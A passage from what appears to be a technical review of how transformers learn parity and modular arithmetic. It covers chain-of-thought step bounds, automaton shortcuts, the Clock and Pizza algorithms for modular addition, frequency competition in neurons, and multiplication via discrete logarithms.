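With chain of thought, a transformer can compute parity one bit at a time instead of all at once. For 1011, it can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new entry depends on only two bits, the previous entry and the next bit of the string. In the third step, for example, the previous entry is 1 and the next bit is 1, so the new entry is 0.

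The sensitivity of each step therefore stays constant as the string grows, and Hahn and Rofin's theorem no longer implies that the solution must be sharp. When they trained a transformer to write running parities, its sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300. The model must still find the right input bit at every step, and a mistake reverses all later entries until another mistake cancels it. If each step were independently right 99.9% of the time, the final answer after 500 steps would be right only about 68% of the time.

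Intermediate steps also make it easier to find the hidden positions. Kim and Suzuki arrange *k*-parity as a tree. With eight relevant bits, the model combines them in pairs to get four results, then two, then the final answer. During training, it receives the correct value of every intermediate result. Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can then learn the task in a single gradient update, with slightly more than *d*² examples.

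Writing out the steps helps because training can now reward each correct step. Suppose bits *a* and *b* combine into *c*. In the +1 and −1 notation, *abc* is always 1, so over 100,000 examples these products add up to 100,000. For a wrong pair of bits, the sum is typically a few hundred, because positive and negative products mostly cancel. The right pair therefore stands out clearly in the gradient.

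Kim and Suzuki also trained four versions of the model on 64-bit strings. The version that received only the final answer learned nothing, and its outputs settled near 0. Another version received feedback on the intermediate results but had to build each step on its own earlier outputs, so its errors accumulated. It got better at the early steps, but its final answers were never better than guessing. The remaining two succeeded. One received the correct earlier results during training, and the other had a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones produced useful values.

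These models' feed-forward layer had a fixed function that turns the average of two bits into their parity, and their attention used only positions. The models only had to learn which positions to combine, and the intermediate labels provided most of that information. So the result is stronger evidence that supervising the steps helps than that extra writing does.

How the model is trained on the steps also matters. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained transformers on parities of 100-bit strings with written steps. When every example took the relevant bits in the same order, the number of examples needed hardly depended on how many bits were relevant. When the order varied between examples, the number needed grew almost in proportion to the number of relevant bits. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues,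 2026) studies reinforcement learning, where the model gets a reward only after producing a correct chain of steps. In their model of the problem, the chance of guessing the whole chain shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, but training on gradually longer chains avoids this.

A model that learns from written steps doesn't always need to keep writing them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can move the steps of *k*-parity into its layers over log₂ *k* training stages, or three stages for eight relevant bits. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer, which learns with written steps and answers directly once training has gradually removed them. A transformer can therefore compute the parity of a hidden subset in a single pass, and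 the written steps mainly help it learn to do so.

For the parity of all the bits, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, compare the two approaches with bounds on the error. For a string of length *T*, the bounds are roughly

- *CT*e^*A* with chain of thought
- *C*e^(*TA*) in a single pass.

Here *C* shrinks as the training set grows, and *A* depends on how sharp a two-bit solution is and how large its weights are. One bound grows linearly with length and the other exponentially, if *A* stays the same. (In the full formula, *A* also depends on *T*.)

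These are upper bounds, so the second one shows only that this method can't guarantee fewer errors, not that single-pass networks actually make exponentially more. The bounds also assume an ideal learner that finds a solution at least as flat, and with weights at least as small, as one Lintilhac and Shaikh built by hand. In their experiments, trained networks met this condition easily, but only on functions built from parities of at most five bits. Hahn and Rofin's theorem and the failed training runs are stronger evidence that single-pass parity is hard.

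### How many steps are necessary?

Writing a running parity for every bit is slow, but Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that a transformer with hard attention needs a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to the length of the string.

The proof extends Hahn's. You can fix a small share of the input bits so that each symbol the model writes depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the string, you can fix those bits too, which determines every written symbol and the final answer while many input bits are still free. Flipping one of the free bits then changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model must get some strings wrong.

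The theorem doesn't extend to soft attention, since the two-layer construction computes parity without any written steps. But the abilities of trained networks seem closer to the hard-attention result. Amiri and colleagues found that, on strings of up to 500 bits, transformers still succeeded when they wrote only every second or third running parity, but not when they skipped more. When they write every third one, each entry depends on four bits. Chains made only of dots, which give the model extra positions but no intermediate results, helped much less, even when they were much longer than the string.

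### Parity as a two-state machine

A finite automaton models a process with limited memory as a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols. Parity needs two states, "even" and "odd", and each 1 switches between them. A recurrent neural network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a stored list of values, so it can copy this procedure directly, and it learns parity easily.

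Liu and colleagues studied how a transformer with few layers can do the same job. It can combine the effects of the symbols in pairs instead of tracking the state. In 1011, the first pair, 10, switches the state once, and the second pair, 11, switches it twice, which leaves it unchanged. The combined effect is one switch, so the answer is odd. Each round of pairing halves the number of pieces, so 100 symbols need only seven rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that this works for every finite automaton. Many automata, including the one for parity, need only a fixed number of layers for inputs of any length. For parity, attention can count the ones and the feed-forward layer can look up whether the count is odd.

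They call any such solution a shortcut because it uses far fewer layers than the string has symbols. A shortcut in this sense can be exactly correct, whereas elsewhere in this field the word usually means a rule that merely scores well on the test data.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on 19 automata with strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including parity, the best of 20 runs reached over 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind, although training was unstable and results varied widely between runs. Chiang and Cholak's transformers never learned parity. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues gave their networks the correct state after every symbol as a training target. At the first few positions, the network only has to find the parity of one, two or three bits, which is easy to learn, and it can build on that at later positions. These targets help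 in the same way as writing out running parities, except that the network never receives its earlier answers as input.

The networks became less accurate when Liu and colleagues made ones more or less common than in training, and accuracy was worst for counts that were rare in training. A random 100-bit string has between 40 and 60 ones about 95% of the time, so a network that looks up the answer for each count gets little training on other counts. The drop in accuracy is good evidence that the networks had learned to count the ones and look up the answer, though it comes from their behaviour and not from inspecting their weights.

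Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings, partly because the network had never used the later positions. Shifting the training strings to random positions helped but didn't solve the problem, since longer strings also contain counts that never came up in training. Hahn and Rofin's theorem suggests a deeper difficulty. Even if training gets very close to a solution that works at every length, the small remaining error in the weights will ruin the answers once the strings are long enough. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) finds a related pattern in one-layer transformers on several tasks. Trained networks do worse on longer inputs when the region of weight settings that solve the task exactly shrinks faster with length.

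Writing out the steps can fix this, at least for parity. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out the states and to attend more to recent positions. These transformers kept perfect accuracy on longer strings and on strings with unusual numbers of ones, just as recurrent networks did.

How well writing out the steps helps a model solve problems longer than those in training depends on the task. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* for one-layer transformers on tasks where the input lists a series of actions and the model writes the state after each one. If exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as in parity, training on short problems is enough to solve much longer ones. The result is weaker when the model follows one of five objects through a series of reorderings. There,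 24 of the 120 possible reorderings move an object from the first place to the second, and this ambiguity keeps attention from concentrating on the right part of the input. The model can then handle problems only a fixed number of times longer than those in training, unless it also trains on its own solutions to longer problems, which doubles the length it can handle in each round.

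## How does a small transformer add modulo a prime?

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113 by rotating around a circle. It turns both numbers into angles, combines them into the angle of the sum, and compares the result with the angle of every possible answer.

### The algorithm

The network uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency *k*. At frequency *k*, adding 1 to a number moves it *k*/*p* of a full turn, where *p* is the modulus. The number *a* therefore has the angle *θa*, where *θ* = 2π*k*/*p*. The network represents this angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. With modulus 113 there are 56 different frequencies, because *k* and 113 − *k* trace the same circle in opposite directions.

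The computation has four steps.

1. The embedding turns *a* and *b* into cos *θa*, sin *θa*, cos *θb* and sin *θb*, for a few frequencies.
2. Attention and the feed-forward layer multiply these values and combine the products to get the angle of the sum:
   - cos *θ*(*a* + *b*) = cos *θa* cos *θb* − sin *θa* sin *θb*
   - sin *θ*(*a* + *b*) = sin *θa* cos *θb* + cos *θa* sin *θb*.
3. The output weights compare this angle with the angle of each candidate answer *c*:
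   - cos *θ*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *θ*(*a* + *b*) cos *θc* + sin *θ*(*a* + *b*) sin *θc*.
4. The network adds up the results for all its frequencies, so the score of *c* is the sum of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*) over *k*.

Step 3 doesn't need to multiply inputs together again, because cos *θc* and sin *θc* are constants that the weights can store. Each cosine in step 4 reaches its maximum of 1 only when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *p*, which means *c* is the right answer. The network doesn't need to check whether *a* + *b* exceeds *p*, because adding a full turn to an angle doesn't change its sine or cosine.

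### A worked example with modulus 7

Let *p* = 7, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, with frequencies 1 and 2. The right answer is 2, because 5 + 4 = 9 = 7 + 2.

At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. The number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The identities in step 2 give

- cosine of the sum: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22
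- sine of the sum: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97.

These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9°, two steps around the circle. At frequency 2, each step is twice as long, so 5 is at 154.3° and 4 is at 51.4°. Their angles add up to 205.7°, which is again the angle of 2.

Comparing these angles with those of the seven candidates gives the scores.

| Candidate *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Score |
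|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer would score only 0.38 higher than its neighbours, 1 and 3. Adding frequency 2 lowers the neighbours' scores and increases the gap to 1.60.

### Why one frequency is not enough

With modulus 113 and a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the runner-up scores cos(2π/113), which is about 0.9985, so the gap is only about 0.0015. Choosing another frequency doesn't widen it. Because 113 is prime, every frequency places the 113 numbers at 113 evenly spaced points, so a wrong answer is always one point away.

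Such a gap is enough for perfect accuracy, but training rewards the network for giving the right answer a high probability, which requires a large gap. For example, a gap of 10 makes one answer about 22,000 times as probable as another. To reach a gap of 10 with one frequency, the network would have to multiply all its scores by about 6,500. Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which discourages such large values by shrinking every weight a little at each step.

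With several frequencies, the network can separate the right answer from the wrong ones without multiplying the scores by as much, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another. At frequency 14, an answer 8 away from the right one scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. An answer 16 away scores over 0.96 at both, but about −0.65 at frequency 52. The network's five main frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, so multiplying the scores by a little over 4 would produce a gap of 10 between them.

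Larger moduli need only a few more frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, if the neurons have learned waves, a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to make wrong answers improbable. The number of frequencies that trained networks use also closely follows a logarithmic curve.

### How the layers multiply

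Step 2 is the hardest for a network because it multiplies a value that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*, while most of a transformer's operations compute fixed weighted sums of their inputs.

Attention can do some of this multiplication, since a head multiplies the information at each position by an attention weight, and both depend on the input. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the weight that the equals sign gives to *a* is close to

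0.5 + *α*(cos *θa* − cos *θb*) + *β*(sin *θa* − sin *θb*),

where *α* and *β* are constants that differ between heads. This formula explains 98% to 99% of the variation in each head's weights. Two of the four heads also pass on information mostly at the same frequency as their attention weights, 35 for one and 52 for the other. Their outputs therefore contain products such as cos *θa* cos *θb*. The other two heads have opposite attention patterns that cancel out, so together they just strengthen the signal at all five frequencies.

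The feed-forward layer has to supply the remaining products. Each of its neurons adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. If the neurons squared their totals instead, two of them could multiply *x* by *y*, because (*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)² = 4*xy*. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) uses this idea to build a network by hand. The expression cos *θ*(*a* + *b* − *c*) expands into a combination of four products, including cos *θa* cos *θb* cos *θc*. Each product takes two neurons, so eight neurons are enough for one frequency.

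ReLU can play a similar role to squaring. It turns *x* into half of *x* plus half of |*x*|, and |*x*|, like *x*², is the same for *x* and −*x*. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, using a feed-forward network with 512 neurons, no attention and modulus 23. They trained it with ReLU, then swapped in other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |*x*| or *x*², but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with *x* or *x*³.

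Nanda and colleagues showed what enters and leaves the feed-forward layer, but not how the layer computes its output from its input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this step in *Modular addition without black-boxes* for transformers with modulus 59 whose attention always gives *a* and *b* equal weight. With equal weights, the feed-forward layer has to do all the multiplying, and these networks learn a somewhat different algorithm.

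In these networks, a neuron receives a wave of the form cos(*θ*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*), where the phase *φ* shifts the wave by a different amount for each neuron. ReLU removes the negative part, and the neuron adds the result to the score of each candidate *c* with weight cos(*θc* + 2*φ*). If the neurons' phases cover the whole circle, their total is close to an integral:

∫ max(0, cos(*θ*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)) cos(*θc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos *θ*(*a* + *b* − *c*),

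with *φ* running from −π to π. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, and the total is the score that the algorithm needs.

The trained weights fit this description well. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, each neuron's output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase. At one frequency, neighbouring phases were about 0.05 radians apart on average, so the rectangles were narrow. They found the same results in another 150 transformers. They could also use the integral to bound the layer's error without running the layer on every pair of numbers.

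### The evidence for the algorithm

Finding waves in a network's scores is weak evidence by itself. If a network handles every sum equally well, its scores may depend only on how far *c* is from the right answer, and any such pattern is a sum of waves. Nanda and colleagues' network provides stronger evidence because it relies on just five frequencies, while an arbitrary pattern would usually need all 56. The same five also appear at each stage of the computation, which strengthens the evidence further.

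The embeddings have noticeable strength at only six frequencies, and the later layers use five of them. For 433 of the 512 feed-forward neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. The output weights combine the neurons into ten signals, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The functions cos *θ*(*a* + *b*) and sin *θ*(*a* + *b*) explain 93% to 98% of the variation in these signals.

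The full network produces about 1.4 million scores, 113 for each of the 12,769 pairs. A sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variation in these scores with only five adjustable numbers, one for the strength of each frequency.

A good fit doesn't prove that the network depends on these waves, so Nanda and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the computation and measured the loss. Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.7.

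| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten signals from the feed-forward layer | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five main frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the scores with the five-cosine formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten signals from the feed-forward layer | 5.3 |

Removing the ten signals makes the network worse than guessing, while removing nearly everything else improves it slightly, so the part of the scores that the formula doesn't explain is mostly noise. Nanda and colleagues then removed frequencies from the scores one at a time. Removing any of the main five clearly raised the loss, and removing any other did no harm.

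Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights gave the same result. Each used three or four main frequencies, which varied between networks. Removing these raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11. The formula also fitted most networks with other moduli, more layers or more training data. Among those trained with weight decay, it fitted worst for a network trained on 80% of the pairs, which had two main frequencies. There it explained only 64% of the variation in the network's scores.

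*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar test on networks with modulus 31, which has 15 frequencies. Recovering 95% of the original accuracy required keeping the strongest 6.7 frequencies on average with the usual training method, and 9.3 with a different learning rule. The training method therefore affects how concentrated the solution is in a few frequencies.

Even the original network only approximates exact rotation. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, studied how its internal values respond to tiny changes in the embeddings. If the network multiplied exactly, moving one input around a tiny circle would move the output around a tiny circle too. Instead, the output typically traced an ellipse 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as it was wide. At 1% to 21% of the points tested, depending on the frequency,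 it moved in the opposite direction.

The network nevertheless answers all 12,769 pairs correctly. In a version saved earlier in training, the distortion at an input had almost no relation to how strongly the network favoured the right answer. This makes sense because the network only receives 113 separate numbers, and training doesn't test what happens between them. The algorithm describes well how the network gets its answers, but the network's parts don't exactly match the trigonometric formulas.

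### How a neuron comes to use one frequency

A neuron's random initial weights contain every frequency, but by the end of training one usually dominates. He et al. explain this as a competition between frequencies within each neuron.

For each frequency, a neuron has a wave in its input weights with strength *α* and phase *φ*, and a wave in its output weights with strength *β* and phase *ψ*. The neuron helps most when the output phase is twice the input phase, as in Yip and colleagues' transformers. The misalignment is therefore *D* = 2*φ* − *ψ*. While all the weights are small, training changes them approximately as follows:

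- d*α*/d*t* = 2*pαβ* cos *D*
- d*β*/d*t* = *pα*² cos *D*
- d*D*/d*t* = −*p*(4*β* − *α*²/*β*) sin *D*.

Each of these equations involves only one frequency, so each frequency grows independently of the others. Growth is fastest when *D* is 0, because the cosine is then largest. Under the third equation, *D* normally moves towards 0, and it moves faster when the waves are stronger. A frequency that starts out strong and well aligned therefore keeps increasing its lead over the others.

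Even a small initial lead is enough for one frequency to dominate a neuron. If a frequency is aligned and *α*² = 2*β*², the second equation becomes d*β*/d*t* = 2*pβ*². If one frequency starts 10% stronger than another, the weaker one has grown only elevenfold by the time the stronger one reaches infinity in this equation. Real weights don't become infinite, because the approximation fails once they are large, but the stronger frequency already dominates by then.

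He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which the random starting weights are the tickets. They prove that if all frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably wins. The proof assumes neurons that square their input, small starting weights and training on all pairs. With ReLU neurons, the winning frequency also creates weak waves at some of its multiples but remains dominant.

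Their analysis starts by splitting the weights into waves, which assumes that waves are the right way to describe them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from the training data instead. If *a* is fixed, the right answer for each *b* lies *a* steps past *b* around the circle, so the data describe a shift. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so training on these shifts affects each frequency separately.

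Wang and colleagues also include weight decay, so even a neuron's strongest frequency fades unless it grows fast enough to outpace the shrinking of the neuron's weights. In their experiments, most neurons' weights shrank towards zero, and the few neurons that grew each had one dominant frequency.

A neuron doesn't always end up with a single frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, studied a network with one ReLU neuron and no weight decay. The neuron starts with a positive output only for 0 + 0, and its weights favour the wrong answers. Training then lowers its output to zero for every pair, and it stops learning. Its final weights have equal strength at all frequencies. An appendix describes another case, in which the neuron stays active but memorises only one sum.

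Memana proves that random starting weights can lead to this outcome for every prime modulus of 5 or more. The result from He and colleagues therefore can't hold for every ReLU neuron and every starting point. But this particular start is very unlikely when the modulus is large, and a network with hundreds of neurons can still work if a few fail.

### How imperfect neurons give a right answer

A neuron with a single frequency still gives a poor answer by itself. For neurons that square their input, He and colleagues show that one neuron's contribution to the score of *c* is proportional to

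cos²(*θ*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [cos *θ*(*a* + *b* − *c*) + 2 cos(*θc* + 2*φ*) + cos(*θ*(*a* + *b* + *c*) + 4*φ*)].

The algorithm needs only the first term in the brackets. The other two can favour wrong answers, and the neuron's phase *φ* determines which ones. In a wide network, the neurons that share a frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so these two terms cancel when the network adds up the neurons' contributions. He et al. call this majority voting.

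The factor in front of the brackets doesn't depend on *φ*, so it doesn't cancel. Multiplying it by the first term gives

½ cos *θ*(*a* + *b* − *c*) + ¼ cos *θ*(2*a* − *c*) + ¼ cos *θ*(2*b* − *c*).

The total therefore peaks at the right answer, but it also has two false peaks, at 2*a* and 2*b*. For 5 + 4 with modulus 23, adding all 11 frequencies gives a score of 10.5 for 9, 4.75 for the false peaks at 8 and 10, and −1 for every other number, up to a common factor. Larger weights or more neurons widen the gap between the right answer and the rest.

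To test how much variety the neurons need, He and colleagues compared networks of 128 neurons with fixed weight sizes and different sets of waves. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. Variety in phase also mattered. When the phases covered only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than guessing.

### Why transformers use so few frequencies

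The network trained by He and colleagues used all 11 frequencies, whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five out of 56. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also finds that, for a more general kind of modular addition, two-layer networks spread their neurons almost evenly over all frequencies.

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compared a one-layer transformer with two feed-forward networks, using modulus 97. They measured how much of the embeddings' energy, the sum of the squared strengths of the waves, was in the five strongest frequencies. The share was 98.5% for the transformer, but 74.7% and 75.6% for the feed-forward networks. An even spread would give about a tenth. They suggest that attention makes the network tend to use fewer frequencies.

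The comparison doesn't establish this. The transformer's five frequencies include frequency 0, which is a constant and carries no information about the number, so only four can help with addition. The networks also had different optimisers and very different amounts of weight decay, and each result comes from a single training run. Since weight decay affects which waves survive, it could explain some or all of the difference.

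## Do all networks find the same method, and does it extend beyond addition?

Nanda and colleagues' network adds two angles by multiplying sines and cosines. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that a small change to the transformer leads to a different method. They called the angle-adding method Clock and the new one Pizza. Researchers still disagree about how different the two are.

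### Clock and Pizza

Both methods start by placing the numbers on a circle. A Clock network adds the two numbers' angles, while a Pizza network finds the midpoint between their positions. With modulus 12, for example, 2 + 4, 1 + 5 and 8 + 10 all give 6, and the midpoints of these pairs lie on one straight line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the line the midpoint falls on determines the answer.

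Finding the line takes only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. Suppose the midpoint is at distance *r* from the centre and at angle *t*, so its coordinates are *x* = *r* cos *t* and *y* = *r* sin *t*. Then

|*x*| − |*y*| = *r*(|cos *t*| − |sin *t*|) ≈ *r* cos 2*t*,

and 2*t* is the angle of the sum. A similar formula gives the sine. The distance *r* equals |cos(*θ*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, where *θ* is again 2π*k*/*p*, so the score of a candidate *c* is

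|cos(*θ*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *θ*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

The Clock score has only the second factor. The first factor weakens the Pizza method because it shrinks when *a* and *b* are far apart on the circle. With modulus 12, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. With modulus 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor can still fall to 0.027. A Pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that numbers far apart on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network's embeddings, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a Clock network.

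Two measures distinguish the methods. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the embedding of *a* and in the embedding of *b*. It is close to 1 for Pizza, which starts by adding the embeddings, and lower for Clock, where the effect of changing *a* depends on *b*. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same *a* − *b*, divided by its spread over all pairs. A low value means the score depends mostly on *a* − *b*, as in Pizza.

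| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Method | Pizza | Clock |

The transformers that Yip and colleagues analysed also gave both numbers equal attention, and their method is a version of Pizza.

Zhong and colleagues then trained transformers whose attention mixed the learned and constant kinds. Networks with mostly learned attention learned the Clock method and those with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza method, with a fairly sharp switch between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to learn the Clock method, probably because a wider network has more capacity to compute absolute values in its feed-forward layer, while each attention weight is still a single number.

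Fitting a formula to the scores is a poor way to identify the method. In a Pizza network reduced to one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, but the Clock formula still explained 75%.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. However, the test for circularity was strict, requiring each of the four main directions of variation in the embeddings to be almost a pure wave, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would fail.

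### One scheme behind both?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of the same algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders modulo the factors of a composite modulus, so it is no use when the modulus is prime.

A single frequency can still act much like a remainder. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, adding 6 to a number moves it one full turn around the circle, so all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6 share a point. The response of a neuron that responds to one part of the circle therefore depends on that remainder. With modulus 67, adding 6 moves the number 66/67 of a turn, so numbers that differ by 6 land close together but not on the same point. The paper calls a run of neighbours on such a circle an approximate coset.

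The network finds the answer by combining several of these groups. Suppose the modulus is 7 and the right answer is 5. A wave with frequency 1 that peaks at 5 is positive for 4, 5 and 6. A wave with frequency 2 that peaks at 5 is positive for 1, 2 and 5. Only 5 is in both groups.

The paper tested this on feed-forward networks and transformers with one to four layers. In most settings, replacing the first-layer neurons with fitted waves left accuracy at 100%. Fitting the later layers of transformers also required waves in *a* + *b*. With modulus 66, networks tended to use frequencies that share a factor with 66, which give exact remainders.

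The experiments also help explain why transformers use so few frequencies. Feed-forward networks with one hidden layer used every frequency when they received each number as a fixed symbol. Adding either a trainable embedding or another layer reduced the frequencies to a handful. Attention therefore isn't needed to produce this reduction, contrary to what Manir and Rupa suggested, but it is still unknown why these additions do so.

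The scheme describes what these networks have in common in very general terms: a few frequencies, neurons that pick out groups containing the answer, and a final layer that adds up their contributions. It does not specify how a network combines *a* with *b*, which is where Clock and Pizza differ.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that Clock does not occur in practice. They assume that each first-layer neuron receives a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. If both waves have the same phase *φ*, the neuron's input is

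cos(*θa* + *φ*) + cos(*θb* + *φ*) = (cos *θa* + cos *θb*) cos *φ* − (sin *θa* + sin *θb*) sin *φ*.

The brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so the neurons at this frequency receive only the information that Pizza uses. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each type and found that the phases usually matched, whether attention was learned or constant. They also examined a group of neurons in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. Two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation in that group's inputs, as in a Pizza.

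This is good but not conclusive evidence that the two kinds of transformer are more alike than their names suggest, because their final scores still depend on *a* − *b* to very different degrees. The assumption about neurons also excludes products such as cos *θa* cos *θb*, which Nanda and colleagues found in the output of two attention heads. The formula may fit most of a neuron's input but miss a small part that matters.

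Feed-forward networks that receive *a* and *b* separately behave differently again. In experiments by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, the phases in these networks didn't match, so the neurons kept the two positions separate and responded about equally strongly to every pair. This agrees with *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which trained such networks with many learning rules and found the same wave-based method every time and never Pizza.

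The networks in those experiments shared an algorithm but differed in how many neurons carried it out. With the usual training method, the first layer's output weights were about as concentrated as if 154 of its 256 neurons contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing. When every neuron received a training signal of the same size, the figure rose to 254. The more spread-out networks withstood the loss of random neurons better, while the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast afterwards.

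### Multiplication becomes addition

A network could use the same waves for multiplication modulo a prime, because this multiplication is addition with the symbols renamed. The renaming replaces each nonzero number with its discrete logarithm. Modulo 7, for example, every nonzero number is a power of 3, and its discrete logarithm is the exponent.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
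| Logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying 4 by 5 modulo 7 can be done by adding their base-3 logarithms, which are also 4 and 5. The sum is 9, or 3 modulo 6, so the product is equivalent to 3³ = 27. Both 27 and 4 × 5 = 20 leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

In 2024, Hiroki Furuta and colleagues reported that transformers trained on multiplication used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that this result came from looking at the numbers in the wrong order. A wave that is smooth when the numbers are ordered by discrete logarithm looks like noise in their usual order, with its strength spread over all frequencies.

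Nguyen trained the same kind of transformer as Nanda and colleagues on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero, and analysed it in both orders. The Gini coefficient in the table is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a few dominate.

| | Usual order | Order of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embeddings | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Main frequencies | none | 4 |
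| Neurons with over 85% of their strength at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The four frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56, and the logarithms repeat after 112 steps. Frequency 56 therefore separates only even logarithms from odd ones, and frequency 8 gives the logarithm modulo 14. Frequencies 2, 8 and 56 all place logarithms 56 steps apart at the same point, so they cannot distinguish 5 from −5 (that is, 108), whose logarithms differ by that amount. Frequency 47 puts those two numbers on opposite sides of its circle. This looks much like the remainder scheme, with exact remainders where the modulus allows them.

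Nguyen found the same pattern for ten primes, and in about 80% of random seeds for modulus 113, but the other networks remain unexplained. The evidence is also weaker than for addition. Waves describe the weights and neurons well, but Nguyen didn't remove the main frequencies to test whether the network fails without them.

The idea of reordering by logarithms is older than Nguyen suggests. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) used it to build a multiplying network by hand, and found similar waves in trained feed-forward networks after reordering their weights. The solution doesn't depend on having a neural network. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing an input with the training examples, and repeatedly adjusted which input features count in the comparison. For multiplication, the table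 of learned features looked random until they reordered it by logarithms, which revealed the same diagonal stripes as for addition.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* also proposes a rule for which formulas networks can learn. The formula must be expressible as *h*(*g*₁(*x*) + *g*₂(*y*)), where each function takes one number modulo *p* and returns another. For multiplication, *g*₁ and *g*₂ are logarithms and *h* reverses the logarithm.

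The cubic *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, which Power and colleagues' networks only memorised, can't have this form. When *x* = 0, the answer is *y*, which takes all 97 values, so both *g*₂ and *h* must give a different output for every input. Any other fixed *x* would then also give 97 different answers as *y* varies. But when *x* = 1, both *y* = 0 and *y* = 96 give 1.

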